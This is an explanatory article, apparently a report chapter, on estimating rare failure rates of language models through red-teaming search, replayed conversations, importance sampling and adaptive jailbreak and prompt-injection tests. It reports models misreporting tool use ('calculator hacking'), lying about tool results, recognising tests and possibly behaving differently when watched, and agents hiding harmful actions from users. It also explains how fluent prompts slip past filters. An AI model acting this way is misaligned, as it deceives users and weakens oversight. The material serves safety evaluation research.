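| Prompts that people wrote to provoke a chatbot | 72 | 3.0% |
| Untrained copy of the tested model | 21 | 2.6% |

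ASTPrompter's success rate was 5.3 times that of the next best method, the fine-tuned model. The paper's abstract gives 5.1 times, with inputs 2.1 times more likely to occur. The 2.1 figure matches the perplexity gap between ASTPrompter and AdvPrompter. The fine-tuned model's passages had slightly lower perplexity than ASTPrompter's, so no single competitor was behind by both amounts. All of these results come from one training run per method.

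The weight $\gamma$ sets the trade-off between eliciting unsafe continuations and keeping passages likely. When Hardy and colleagues varied it between 0 and 1, low values gave more unsafe continuations and more surprising passages. Yet within each method's output, the less surprising passages elicited unsafe continuations more often. An agent trained only to elicit them therefore moves away from likely text even though likely text works well, which is the team's main argument for including perplexity in the reward.

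The team also trained one agent against each of four models and tested every agent on all four. The average unsafety score depended almost entirely on the agent. The one trained against Mistral 7B scored between 0.66 and 0.76 on all four models, while those trained against Llama and Qwen scored between 0.2 and 0.25. A model that only continues text tends to follow the direction of its input, so these scores may reflect where the agent steers the text more than weaknesses specific to one model.

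### When a likely text is a likely message

The third term measures how likely the tested model is to write the agent's passage itself. This matters because a model generating a long text could produce the same passage without any help. Hardy and colleagues also argue that low-perplexity passages are more likely to come up in benign use. That inference requires the model's probabilities to resemble how often people type things, and their results cast doubt on this. Under the model, human-written prompts had more than three times the perplexity of text from an untrained copy of it.

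That comparison somewhat overstates the gap, because the people were trying to provoke a chatbot and the program sampled the models' text with settings that favour predictable tokens. But there are good reasons to expect a gap for ordinary messages too. A frightened parent might type "t1 son 340 what do i do rn", and a model trained largely on edited prose would probably assign those tokens low probability. It would assign much higher probability to the tokens in an encyclopedia's opening sentence about diabetes, but few people would send that sentence to a chatbot as a question.

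Training a model as a chat assistant does not solve the problem, because assistants learn to write replies to users. *Flipping the Dialogue* (2025) found that assistants prompted to play the user simulate people poorly, and instead trained models on the users' side of a large collection of real conversations. Assistants performed worse when talking to one of these models than when talking to the less realistic simulated users. Such a model would be a better source for the third term, provided the people in the collection resemble the product's future users.

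Even an accurate model of users would assign a tiny probability to any single message. At a perplexity of 20, a 20-token message has a probability of about $10^{-26}$, so nobody will ever send most of the messages that a search finds. Testers need the combined probability of all messages that trigger the same weakness. The categories in abstractive red-teaming are one way to group these messages, but testers can infer little about the size of a group from the perplexity of one wording.

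Another reason to look for low-perplexity prompts, according to Hardy and colleagues, is that they are harder to filter. Some defences reject text to which a model assigns low probability, and an attacker could use a fluent prompt to get past them. Because the filter computes this probability, it is a much better measure of an attacker's chance of passing the filter than of an ordinary user's chance of typing the prompt.

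### Replaying recorded conversations

A developer with an earlier product already has a sample of what people send. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (June 2026) announced a method that replays conversations from an earlier model with a new one. Suppose a parent asked the old model about a child's blood glucose, received an answer, and then asked a follow-up question. The method keeps the conversation through the follow-up question and deletes the rest. The new model writes the next reply, and a grader (another language model) checks it for a fixed list of failures.

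Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe the full procedure and test its forecasts. Write $h_i$ for a recorded conversation up to and including a user's message, $D_{\text{old}}$ for the distribution of such conversations under the old model, and $p_{\text{new}}$ for the new model. The forecast rate of a failure type $c$ is

$$\hat{r}_c = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbb{1}\{\text{the grader finds } c \text{ in } y_i\}, \qquad h_i \sim D_{\text{old}}, \quad y_i \sim p_{\text{new}}(\cdot \mid h_i).$$

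This method estimates a failure probability in the usual way, with recorded traffic in place of $p$. The testers only need to draw messages at the right frequencies, so they don't have to calculate how likely each message is. After release, they run the same graders on real conversations with the new model and compare the failure rates.

The team used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from four releases in the GPT-5 series, between August 2025 and March 2026. They tracked 20 types of failure, some involving prohibited content, such as hate or help with violence, and others involving misconduct by the model, such as lying about what a tool had returned. The sample excluded business customers, developers using OpenAI's API, conversations with attached files, and users who had not agreed to let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. It included any remaining attackers, so each rate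 covers both ordinary users and attackers.

The replay also covers only one reply at a time. The recorded conversation contains the old model's earlier answers, but real users will react to the new model's answers. In early experiments, the team did not get meaningfully better forecasts by simulating several turns.

### How good the forecasts were

The main comparison was with Challenging Prompts, a test set that OpenAI uses in its launch decisions. It consists of real prompts from production traffic, selected because they had made OpenAI's models fail. *GPT 5 6 August Updates* describes them as cases that the existing models were not yet handling ideally. Nobody wrote the prompts as attacks for the test, although some senders may have wanted a harmful answer. The comparison is therefore between a random sample of real prompts and a sample selected for past failures, and it does not show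 whether prompts from ordinary users or from attackers better predict future failure rates.

Both methods covered nine types of prohibited content. In 13 cases, the real rate of one type changed by a factor of at least 1.5 from one release to the next. The simulation predicted the direction of the change in 12 of these cases (92%) and Challenging Prompts in 7 (54%). Three of the six misses by Challenging Prompts concerned extremist content, where every model had a failure rate of zero on the set, so it predicted no change. In the other ten cases, the simulation was right nine times and Challenging Prompts seven times. Across all 27 comparisons, including those where the real rate changed less, the simulation was right 20 times and Challenging Prompts 16 times.

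One of the misses shows how selection can mislead. Between GPT-5 and GPT-5.1, replies that helped with violent wrongdoing fell from 35.2 to 19.7 per 100,000 in real use. The simulation predicted a fall, but the failure rate on Challenging Prompts rose from 1.8% to 4.1%. A new model can do worse on the requests that earlier models failed on and still do better on other requests, which are far more common. GPT-5.1 also failed about 200 times as often on the selected prompts as in real use.

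Williams and colleagues registered three hypotheses about GPT-5.4 before they looked at its real failure rates. The first was that the simulation would be more accurate than the simplest forecast, which is that every rate stays the same as for the previous model. The results did not support this hypothesis ($p = 0.66$). The simulation had lower error on 11 of the 20 failure types, but not on average.

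The second hypothesis was that the simulation would give more accurate estimates than Challenging Prompts. It did so for six of nine types, with $p = 0.047$. The team does not treat this as a confirmed prediction because, after seeing the results, they corrected a mistake that had made Challenging Prompts look worse. They had also improved the simulation after GPT-5.4's release, though before looking at the outcomes. The results were consistent with the third hypothesis, that no new kind of misconduct would appear in more than about one in 35,000 replies. That hypothesis assumes that their audit would detect any new behaviour that appears at least ten times in the sample.

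The simulation beat the no-change forecast for 8 of the 11 types whose rates had changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but for only 3 of the other 9. Large changes matter most for a release decision, but splitting the types this way favours the simulation, because a no-change forecast is bound to be wrong where the change was large. Nobody knows before a release which types will change that much.

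The largest error was on "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator but behaves as if it had searched for something. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies from GPT-5.4, and the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times the prediction. A forecast of no change from GPT-5.2's rate of 11.0 would have been off by a factor of about three. The median error was much smaller, a factor of 1.5 according to OpenAI, so a forecast of 10 per 100,000 would typically mean a real rate of about 7 or 15.

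To find the cause of the large errors, the team replayed GPT-5.4's own conversations with GPT-5.4. The users' messages now came from the right distribution, so any error had to come from the simulated environment, such as differences in how the program ran the model or its tools. The environment accounted for most of the largest errors. With a perfect environment, the worst error would have been a factor of about 2.5. The old model's traffic was therefore a fairly good guide to what the next model's users would send, at least between similar releases a few months apart. The team warns that this may not hold after a large change in what a model can do.

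The mix of messages also changes without a new model. For many failure types, the rate varied more from week to week within one release than between releases, although system updates during those weeks may partly explain this. The researchers sampled from a long period to cover more kinds of use, but now think the most recent traffic might have been a better choice.

An agent that edits files or calls other programs is harder to replay, because its next step depends on the state of a computer that has since changed. Letting an unreleased model act on live systems could also cause the harm the test is meant to predict. Williams and colleagues therefore had another language model imitate the tools' responses in 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI employees. At first, a model comparing real and simulated sessions mistook the simulated one for the real one only 11.6% of the time. The rate rose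 to 49.5%, close to the 50% expected from guessing, when the imitating model could consult the original session, a copy of the code from that time, past tool responses and read-only network services. According to Futurum Group's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI later simulated more than 54,000 internal coding tasks for GPT-6 Astra, which drew about half as many serious warnings as its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

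### What users do after a failure

A replayed conversation ends with the new model's reply, so it can't show how the user would have reacted. In *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage*, Sheahan (2026) used the reactions of users in recorded ChatGPT conversations to look for failures that nobody had listed in advance. Sheahan used language models to find conversations in which the user's mood worsened and then to judge whether the chatbot had contributed. Such conversations were about twice as likely as others to contain a violation of OpenAI's published rules for its models.

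One user asked a chatbot for an Excel macro to delete selected data, in words that could mean either certain cells or entire rows. The chatbot supplied code that deleted entire rows without a warning or a backup, and the user lost all the data. AutoElicit, Jones and colleagues' search for innocent instructions that lead to harm, found much the same weakness by rewording requests to tidy up files. Because the ambiguous Excel request came from a real user rather than a search, it is evidence that this kind of triggering condition occurs in ordinary use.

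The method works only after release and misses harm that leaves no trace in the conversation. For example, a parent who follows bad advice about insulin may thank the chatbot and leave.

### Whether a model can tell that it is being tested

Another advantage of using real conversations as test inputs is that they do not look like tests. Williams and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 complete transcripts of its own conversations and had it classify each one as real use or an evaluation. They also used a separate monitor to detect "metagaming", meaning reasoning about how the model is being overseen or graded.

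| Conversations with GPT-5.2 | Classified as a test | Metagaming in the reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Real use | 5.4% | 0.12% |
| Simulated deployment | 5.1% | 0.08% |
| Tests for scheming | 99.99% | 62% |
| Tests for cheating on tasks | 100% | 76% |
| SWE-Bench (programming problems) | 100% | 29% |
| AIME (mathematics competition) | 99.9% | 1.5% |

The model classified at least 98.9% of the transcripts from each traditional evaluation as tests. It mostly relied on obvious cues, such as exam-style questions. The real conversations it misclassified often came from users trying out the chatbot or asking for help with school assignments.

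If a model behaves differently when it detects a test, the failure rate measured in testing can differ from the rate users encounter. Suppose a model fails in 10 of every 10,000 replies when it sees no sign of a test, and in 1 of every 10,000 when it does. If it recognises 99% of test conversations, testers will measure about 1.1 failures per 10,000 replies. If it also mistakes 5% of real conversations for tests, users will encounter about 9.6 per 10,000, almost nine times as many. Running more test conversations would make the measurement more precise but would not close this gap.

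Researchers disagree about how strongly a model's recognition that it is being tested affects its behaviour. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites Schoen and colleagues, who changed how often a model acted covertly by adding thoughts about being tested to its reasoning or removing them. It also cites Abdelnabi and Salem, who found that the size and direction of such effects vary between models. By contrast, *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites Knecht and colleagues, who found that reasoning models' statements about being tested have little effect on what they do.

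GPT-5.2 could identify nearly all the AIME mathematics problems as tests when told to classify them, but it rarely reasoned about oversight while solving them. A high recognition rate therefore doesn't show how much recognition affects a model's behaviour. The written reasoning may also be incomplete, since a model can recognise a test without mentioning it. Testers can't easily correct a measured failure rate for an effect whose size they don't know. *A Calibrated Instrument* mentions an outside evaluator that declined to give an assessment of a model's alignment because the model appeared to recognise the evaluation. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) warns that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability and that readers should consider it alongside the findings on test recognition.

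### Public conversations as a substitute

Outside researchers can't replay ChatGPT's private traffic, but they can use WildChat, a public collection of a million conversations from 2023 and 2024. Its creators offered people free access to ChatGPT if they agreed to have their conversations published. Williams and colleagues replayed 100,000 of the conversations with three GPT-5-series models. The resulting forecasts were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from recent private traffic. The WildChat forecasts were right about which of two models behaved better 63.9% of the time, against 50% for guessing.

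Recorded conversations can also reveal a failure that did not exist when they were recorded, as long as the trigger was already common. Calculator hacking first appeared with GPT-5.1, yet Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, found that GPT-5.1 did it about as often on the older WildChat conversations as in real use. People had been sending the triggering messages for years before a model reacted to them in this way.

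WildChat is a much poorer guide where people's use of chatbots has changed. Sheahan and Carroll identified the six failure types most related to agents, such as lying about tools or claiming to have finished work. The errors for these were about 37 times larger than for the other types. About two thirds of the sampled conversations had no more than two user messages, and 3% were only a greeting, so the sample contains few of the long tasks that people now give to agents.

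Sheahan and Carroll also used WildChat to compare models from four companies. An OpenAI model judged each reply and may have favoured OpenAI's own models, although a different OpenAI judge produced nearly the same ranking. For 11 models, they compared the ranking with one from Petri, the tool whose auditor agent invents scenarios to draw out serious misconduct. The two rankings agreed on 53 of 55 pairs of models. Models that behave well in ordinary conversations may also behave well under deliberate pressure, or, as Sheahan and Carroll point out, Petri's overall score may mostly reflect common faults such as poor instruction-following. In that case, the agreement would be little evidence about rare and serious failures.

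### Failures too rare for the sample

A random sample of conversations runs into the same difficulty as random testing of a safe aircraft. If a failure occurs once in 10 million conversations, the chance that a sample of one million contains at least one case is

$$1 - (1 - 10^{-7})^{1{,}000{,}000} \approx 9.5\%.$$

OpenAI says the rarest failures its experiments can practically detect occur about once in 200,000 messages. In a service that handles a billion conversations, a failure rate of one in 10 million still means about 100 failures, and the simulation would most likely not have revealed them beforehand.

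Williams and colleagues suggest sampling more heavily from conversations where failures are likely and then correcting for the selection, which is importance sampling applied to recorded traffic. Testers need some idea of which conversations those are, and they have no reason to sample more of the conversations that contain a trigger nobody suspects.

### Importance sampling on a model's answers

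Several groups applied importance sampling to language models in 2026, but mostly to the answers, which vary from one try to the next. Write $e(x)$ for the elicitation probability, the chance that a single answer to the query $x$ is harmful. The overall failure rate is its average over what people send:

$$P_{\text{fail}} = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim p}\big[e(x)\big], \qquad e(x) = P(y \text{ is harmful} \mid x).$$

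In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) estimate $e(x)$ for one query at a time. They first add a fixed pattern to the model's internal activations to create an unsafe version that gives harmful answers more often. They then sample answers from a proposal distribution based on this version and use importance-sampling weights to estimate how often the original model would give a harmful answer.

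Here the numerator of the weight comes from the tested model itself, so testers with access to the model can calculate it exactly. In driving, the numerator comes from an assumed model of traffic or sensor noise, which may be wrong. Even with an exact numerator, the estimate can fail if the proposal almost never produces some of the harmful answers the original model gives, or if the judge misclassifies them. To keep the proposal close to the original model, the team can mix the two models' token probabilities or switch back to the original after the first part of an answer.

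The method matched the results of plain sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer answers. Plain sampling had already shown that a single answer per request is a poor test. On 313 openly harmful requests, Llama 3.1 8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% when it always chose the most likely next token. With 10,000 sampled answers per request, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74.0%.

Angell and colleagues also found that small changes in wording can greatly change the chance of a harmful answer. They had another model write 25 paraphrases of each request, none meant to trick the tested model. When asked about the best way to spread xenophobic attitudes, Llama 3.1 8B had an estimated chance of about one in eight million of giving a harmful answer. For the paraphrase most likely to get one, which asked for the leading method to encourage xenophobic stances, the chance was 28%. Even a precise estimate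 for one wording can therefore be far off for a user who asks the same thing in other words.

Other methods reach rarer answers or need less preparation. Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, alter the model's weights instead of its activations and estimate probabilities as low as one in a billion. For the rarest events in their most easily checked experiments, such as specific tokens appearing in the output, this was on average over 800 times as efficient as plain sampling, even with training included. But on a small model, with 128 answers per estimate, the estimates for events rarer than one in 10 million could still be off by a factor of about 16. Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, do not need a separate unsafe model. They sample from the original model and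 periodically shift the sampling toward unfinished answers that seem to be leading to the rare event. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) keeps the prompt fixed and repeatedly edits the answer.

All four methods estimate $e(x)$ but not $p(x)$. Suppose two failures each occur once in 10 million conversations. The first is equally likely in every conversation, so testers could measure it by importance sampling on the answers to a handful of recorded messages. The second happens every time a user mentions a certain combination of circumstances, which comes up in only one conversation in 10 million. A sample of a million conversations has about a 90% chance of not containing that combination, and if it doesn't, sampling more answers to the messages in it would not reveal the failure.

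Testers can use importance sampling over inputs when they know the prior. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2026) defined its own prior by generating about 100,000 versions of each of several school mathematics problems and making every version equally likely. Failures were concentrated in certain versions. In a problem about juggling balls, 82% of the errors by OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b occurred when the fraction of blue balls was 2/7. The team learned to sample more of the values that caused errors and then reweighted the results, which required up to 156 times fewer answers than uniform sampling.

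Their estimates are correct if every version of a problem is equally common. Nobody has a comparable list of the questions parents ask about insulin, showing what share of parents don't mention the last dose. Angell and colleagues used small ready-made sets of queries. They suggest building a model of ordinary users' prompts and estimating failure rates from it, but leave this to future work.

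## Why an attacker has no fixed input distribution

Testers who had a complete record of what parents asked a chatbot about insulin this year could estimate fairly well how often it would give parents dangerous advice next year. A complete record of this year's attacks would be a much worse guide to next year's, because attackers see the replies. They keep and share the messages that work and drop the rest. How often they send a message therefore depends on whether it works, and so on the system's weaknesses. A prior that testers fitted before release describes attackers who had not yet seen the system.

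The distribution can change quickly. Suppose attackers start with 1,000 wordings of a harmful request, all equally common. One wording works half the time, and each of the others works once in 1,000 tries. Write $a_t(x)$ for the share of attacks that use wording $x$ in round $t$, and $e(x)$ for the chance that it works. If attackers choose wordings in proportion to their successes in the previous round, then

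$$a_{t+1}(x) = \frac{a_t(x)\,e(x)}{\sum_{x'} a_t(x')\,e(x')}.$$

The most effective wording accounts for 0.1% of attacks in the first round, 33% in the second and 99.6% in the third. The attack success rate rises from 0.15% to 17% and then to almost 50%, although the chatbot stays the same. Blocking that wording would change the distribution of attacks again.

### A one-in-a-billion failure

Suppose a group of inputs that trigger a failure has a combined probability of one in a billion in ordinary use. In a million natural exposures, the expected number of failures is

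$$10^6 \times 10^{-9} = 0.001.$$

Engineers who expect only ordinary use could reasonably leave this failure for later.

Suppose a message triggers the failure only if it gets nine details right, and each detail has ten options. That makes a billion combinations, so an attacker who guesses blindly needs about a billion tries. But if the replies become slightly less guarded with each correct detail, the attacker can work out one detail at a time. The attacker then has only 90 options to test, and trying each one 40 times to average out the randomness in the replies takes 3,600 tries. After that, the attacker can send the successful combination as often as the service allows.

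This shortcut depends on feedback. If the replies reveal no progress until all nine details are right, the attacker can only guess. But attackers can also develop an attack on a different system. *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (2026) includes a transfer setting, in which the attacker optimises web pages against one agent and then uses them to attack another, without sending the new target any test queries.

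### Who moves first

Gilmer and colleagues describe attack and defence as a game in which the order of play matters. If the attacker moves first, with a method that ignores the defender's model, the method defines a fixed distribution of inputs, $a$. The defender can collect samples from it and train on them. Write $L(d, x)$ for the damage that input $x$ does under defence $d$. The defender's problem is then

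$$\min_{d} \; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim a}\big[L(d, x)\big].$$

If the defender moves first, the attacker chooses $a$ after seeing the defence, from the set $Q$ of distributions within the attacker's means:

$$\min_{d} \; \max_{a \in Q} \; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim a}\big[L(d, x)\big].$$

In the first problem, the defender can estimate $a$ from data. In the second, $a$ does not exist until the defender has chosen $d$.

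Gilmer and colleagues argue that unclear rules about whether the attacker or the defender moves first led to a cycle of published defences and refutations. Several groups had built programs that detect adversarial images by their unusual statistics, which is easy if the attacker must move first. Carlini and Wagner then broke many of these detectors.

Attackers and defenders usually take turns adapting. An email provider retrains its filter on last week's spam, and spammers then adjust to the new filter. This reactive defence works well enough when each successful attack does little damage, such as delivering one unwanted advertisement. It works poorly for an agent that can delete a company's files, because the first successful attack may be a disaster.

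### Fixed and adaptive attacks

The prompts in a test set of known attacks are chosen before the defence responds. *A Layered Input-Output Defense for Open-Weight Language Models under Adaptive Jailbreak Attack* (2026) points out that these prompts never adjust to the defence's response, whereas an attacker who reads the response can learn where the defence is weak.

In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested 12 published defences of language models with attacks adapted to each defence. Some of the defences were meant to stop jailbreaks, in which users get a model to break its developer's rules, and others to stop prompt injections. The originally reported attack success rate was near zero for most of the defences, but the adaptive attacks raised it above 90% for most of them. For two prompt-injection defences, the rate was as low as 1% with a benchmark's fixed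 attacks and above 95% with adaptive ones. The team also held an online competition with more than 500 participants, who succeeded in every scenario, while the fixed attack succeeded in none.

The team gave its attackers a lot of computing power and chose the attack most likely to work against each defence. The results show that the defences can fail, but not how many real attackers would have the skill or money to defeat them.

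Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 reports a fixed test and an adaptive one. The fixed test used prompt injections from public competitions run by the security company Gray Swan. An attacker succeeded 0.1% of the time with one attempt and 1.0% within fifteen. The adaptive test used an automated attacker that Gray Swan had trained on 40 coding scenarios against earlier Claude models. On the same scenarios, 9.26% of its attempts against Fable 5.1 succeeded. With 200 attempts per scenario, it succeeded at least once in 31 of the 40.

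The two tests also rank Anthropic's models differently. On the fixed collection, attackers succeeded against Claude Opus 5 within fifteen attempts 4.8% of the time, almost five times as often as against Fable 5.1. But the trained attacker succeeded less often against Opus 5 than against Fable 5.1, with 2.68% of its attempts on Opus 5 working. The tests use different scenarios, which may explain part of the reversal. Still, a customer who relied on the fixed collection could choose the model that is easier for a trained attacker to exploit.

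Results on a fixed collection of attacks also depend on which models the attacks were meant for. Anthropic notes that models targeted in the competitions usually do worse on the resulting benchmark because participants tailored their attacks to them, so it reports results only for models that were not targets. The score also changes as the collection grows. Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection*, quotes a success rate of 2.0% within fifteen attempts against Opus 5 in July. The rate was 4.8% in September, after Anthropic had added nine scenarios and 670 attacks to its report, though other changes to the test may also have contributed to the increase.

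Competitions give participants a reason to keep looking for new attacks. In one three-week event, Gray Swan counted 8,648 successes in more than 272,000 attempts by 464 people. An attempt succeeded only if the agent did something harmful and hid it from the user. Success rates ranged from 0.5% to 8.5% across 13 models.

A long run of failed attacks is also weaker evidence of safety than an equally long run of ordinary use without failures. If inputs come from a fixed distribution, 6,000 trials without a failure put the failure rate below one in 2,000 with 95% confidence. Willison (2026) discusses 6,000 failed attempts at prompt injection and warns that they don't guarantee that a more sophisticated attacker would fail. The calculation doesn't apply to that attacker, whose inputs come from a different distribution.

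### The arithmetic of repeated attempts

The calculation for the nurse who kept rephrasing a question also applies to an attacker. If each of $N$ independent attempts succeeds with probability $p$, all of them fail with probability $(1-p)^N$, so the chance of at least one success is

$$P_N = 1 - (1-p)^N.$$

If each of $N$ independent attempts succeeds with probability $p$, the chance of at least one success is $1-(1-p)^N$. When $Np$ is small, this is close to $Np$, so doubling the attempts roughly doubles the chance. With $p = 1\%$, an attacker needs 69 attempts for a 50% chance of success and 299 for a 95% chance.

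Published results usually rise more slowly than the formula predicts. The table compares the formula with figures from Anthropic and Schneier, from The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, and from VentureBeat, which reported tests of Claude Opus 4.6 operating a computer through its graphical interface.

| Model under attack | Success per attempt | Attempts | Formula | Measured |
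|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 (The Decoder) | 4.7% | 10 | 38% | 33.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (The Decoder) | 4.7% | 100 | 99% | 63% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (Schneier) | 3.1% | 15 | 38% | 20.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, graphical interface (VentureBeat) | 17.8% | 200 | almost 100% | 78.6% |
| Claude Fable 5.1, coding, with an added injection detector (Anthropic) | 2.05% | 200 | 98% | 45% |

The likely reason is that some scenarios are much harder than others. Suppose attacks work 4% of the time in half the scenarios and never in the other half. The average is 2%, for which the formula predicts a 98% chance of success within 200 attempts. In fact, the attacker succeeds in nearly all of the first half and none of the second, or about 50% overall. More generally, if $\theta$ is the chance of success per attempt in a given scenario, then

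$$\mathbb{E}\big[1-(1-\theta)^N\big] \;\le\; 1-\big(1-\mathbb{E}[\theta]\big)^N.$$

Attempts within a single scenario can also depend on each other. An attacker succeeds more often than the formula predicts if they learn from each reply, and less often if the service suspends their account. If a model always chooses the most likely next token, sending it the same message again normally doesn't raise the chance of success.

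Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, take differences between requests into account. They assume that the success chances of different requests follow a Beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1. Their main estimator takes the measured success rate after $n$ attempts per request, $S_n$, and forecasts the rate after $N$ attempts:

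$$S_N \approx 1 - (1 - S_n)\left(\frac{n}{N}\right)^{\alpha}.$$

The exponent $\alpha$ comes from the fitted curve and is small when attacks on many requests have a close to zero chance of success per attempt. For example, if attacks have succeeded on 60% of requests after 100 attempts and $\alpha$ is 0.4, the forecast for 1,000 attempts is 84%.

The team tested the estimator on 159 harmful requests, with three automated attackers, two target models and two judges. From 100 attempts per request, it forecast the success rate after 1,000 attempts with an average error of 1.66 percentage points. A simpler method, which applies $1-(1-p)^N$ to each request's own observed rate, was off by 12.04 points. It underestimates risk because it treats a request with no successes in 100 attempts as impossible to exploit.

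The best attacker also depended on the number of attempts. Against OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini, the simplest of the three attackers was at first less successful than a specially trained one, but had overtaken it by the fifteenth attempt. After 1,000 attempts, the simple attacker had succeeded on 92.6% of requests and the trained one on 75.2%, according to one of the judges. A test with one attempt per request would have wrongly ranked the trained attacker as the greater threat. The estimator still assumes that attempts on the same request are independent, so it does not describe an attacker who improves from one attempt to the next.

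### Forecasting from hundreds of queries to tens of thousands

Developers often have to forecast the risk from far more queries than they can test. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) do this with elicitation probabilities, where $e(x)$ is the probability that query $x$ produces a harmful answer. Even if every sampled answer in a test was safe, some queries may have been more likely than others to produce a harmful one. The highest elicitation probabilities show how the risk grows as users send more queries.

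The paper defines the worst-query risk of $n$ queries as the highest elicitation probability among them:

$$\max_{i \le n} \; e(x_i).$$

The aggregate risk is the chance that at least one answer is harmful if the model answers each query once:

$$1 - \prod_{i=1}^{n} \big(1 - e(x_i)\big).$$

If all queries have the same elicitation probability, this becomes the formula for repeated attempts. The aggregate risk can be high even when no single query is very dangerous. A third measure, behaviour frequency, is the share of queries whose elicitation probability exceeds a chosen threshold.

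To forecast these quantities, the team estimates $Q(n)$, the level that one query in $n$ reaches or exceeds:

$$P\big(e(x) \ge Q(n)\big) = \frac{1}{n}.$$

They rely on extreme-value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima. They convert each elicitation probability into a score, $\psi = -\log(-\log e(x))$, and assume that the tail of the scores resembles that of a Gumbel distribution, one of the standard distributions for maxima. The logarithm of the share of queries above a given score then falls along a nearly straight line. The team fits this line to the ten highest scores in the test and extends it:

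$$\log \frac{1}{n} = a\,\psi(n) + b, \qquad Q(n) = e^{-e^{-\psi(n)}}.$$

Every tenfold increase in $n$ therefore multiplies $-\log Q(n)$ by the same factor. Suppose one query in 100 has an elicitation probability of at least $10^{-6}$, and one in 1,000 has at least $10^{-4}$. The exponent has shrunk by a third, from 6 to 4. Shrinking it by another third gives about $10^{-2.7}$, or 0.2%, for one query in 10,000, and a further third gives about 1.7% for one in 100,000. Testers who saw only the first 1,000 queries would probably have seen no harmful answers.

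For the main experiments, a language model wrote 100,000 queries on each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological topics. The team tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the base versions of both. They usually measured the probability of a specific harmful sentence, which they could calculate without sampling answers. This probability is a proxy, because a model can give the same information in other words.

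When the team used 900 queries to forecast the worst-query risk among 90,000, 86% of forecasts were within one order of magnitude of the true value (for a forecast of 1%, a true risk between 0.1% and 10%). Across all combinations of test and deployment size, 72% of forecasts were that close. The average error, measured on a logarithmic scale, was a factor of about 50, compared with about 250 for a simpler method that fits a curve to all the queries instead of only the highest scores. The new method underestimated the risk in 34% of cases and the simpler one in 72%. For aggregate risk, forecasts from 1,000 queries were off by an average factor of about 20.

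In a smaller but more realistic experiment, the team sampled full answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku and checked whether they contained a key piece of the harmful information. The average error was a factor of only about 1.5. The method also worked for queries that were not attacks. The team used a small sample of instructions that developers might give a model to forecast how likely the model was to choose a misaligned answer, such as one that seeks power, under the worst instructions in a larger set. The average error was 5 percentage points, although the tests used synthetic multiple-choice questions.

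All these forecasts assume that test queries and later queries come from the same distribution. The paper describes its attackers as "non-adaptive" and notes that real attackers may adjust their queries to the model. The results therefore show what to expect from 100 times as many attacks of the same kind.

Suppose the worst of 90,000 queries has an elicitation probability of 1%. An attacker who sends each query once has a 1% chance of getting a harmful answer from that query. An attacker who recognises it as promising and sends it 300 times has a 95% chance, without needing a new query. The worst-query risk is still useful for assessing such an attacker, but the aggregate risk no longer describes what will happen. Jones, Tong and colleagues suggest that developers also track the highest elicitation probability after release and update the forecasts as users' queries change.

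### Measuring effort instead of likelihood

Testers who can't say how likely an attack is can still describe who might attack and what they could do. Wang, Knight and colleagues (2025), in *A Red Teaming Roadmap Towards System-Level Safety*, list questions a realistic threat model should answer, including how many attackers there are, what they want, what resources and access they have, and whether they can query the model repeatedly.

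The answers help testers estimate whether an attack is worthwhile. If each independent attempt costs $c$ and succeeds with probability $p$, an attacker needs $1/p$ attempts on average. An attacker who can keep trying expects to profit if the payoff $V$ satisfies

$$V > \frac{c}{p}.$$

If each attempt costs ten cents and one in 10,000 succeeds, a success costs $1,000 on average. An attacker who would gain $200 has no reason to start, but ten people who could each gain $200 from the same method would gain $2,000 in total. The payoff therefore has to include the gains of everyone with whom the attacker might share the method.

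The service can also limit the number of attempts. If it bans an attacker with probability $b$ after each failure, the chance of succeeding before a ban is

$$\frac{p}{p + (1-p)\,b}.$$

With $p = 1\%$ and $b = 5\%$, the attacker's chance of success is about 17%, whereas unlimited attempts would almost certainly succeed. Wang, Knight and colleagues argue that realistic tests of a model offered through a service should limit the number of queries, because developers can ban users and patch weaknesses. If a model's weights are public, testers should instead assume that attackers can retrain it, which is usually enough to remove its safeguards.

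The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) measures attacks by the working time they require. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* compares two models released six months apart. In tests on biological misuse, AISI's experts took 10 minutes to find a universal jailbreak (a method that works for many harmful requests) for the first model and more than seven hours for the second, about 40 times as long. AISI has found a universal jailbreak in every system it has tested, so counting the systems that have one would not have shown this improvement.

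These times depend on the attacker's skill and on the subject of the request. AISI expects that a novice would need far longer than its experts. It found that the same model can be much easier to jailbreak for requests outside biology. A model that complies with a harmful request may still give wrong information or information that a novice can't use.

Effort estimates also go out of date. The 10-minute attack used a publicly known weakness, while the seven-hour attack required a new method. If someone published the new method before the developer fixed the weakness, the next attacker might need only minutes.

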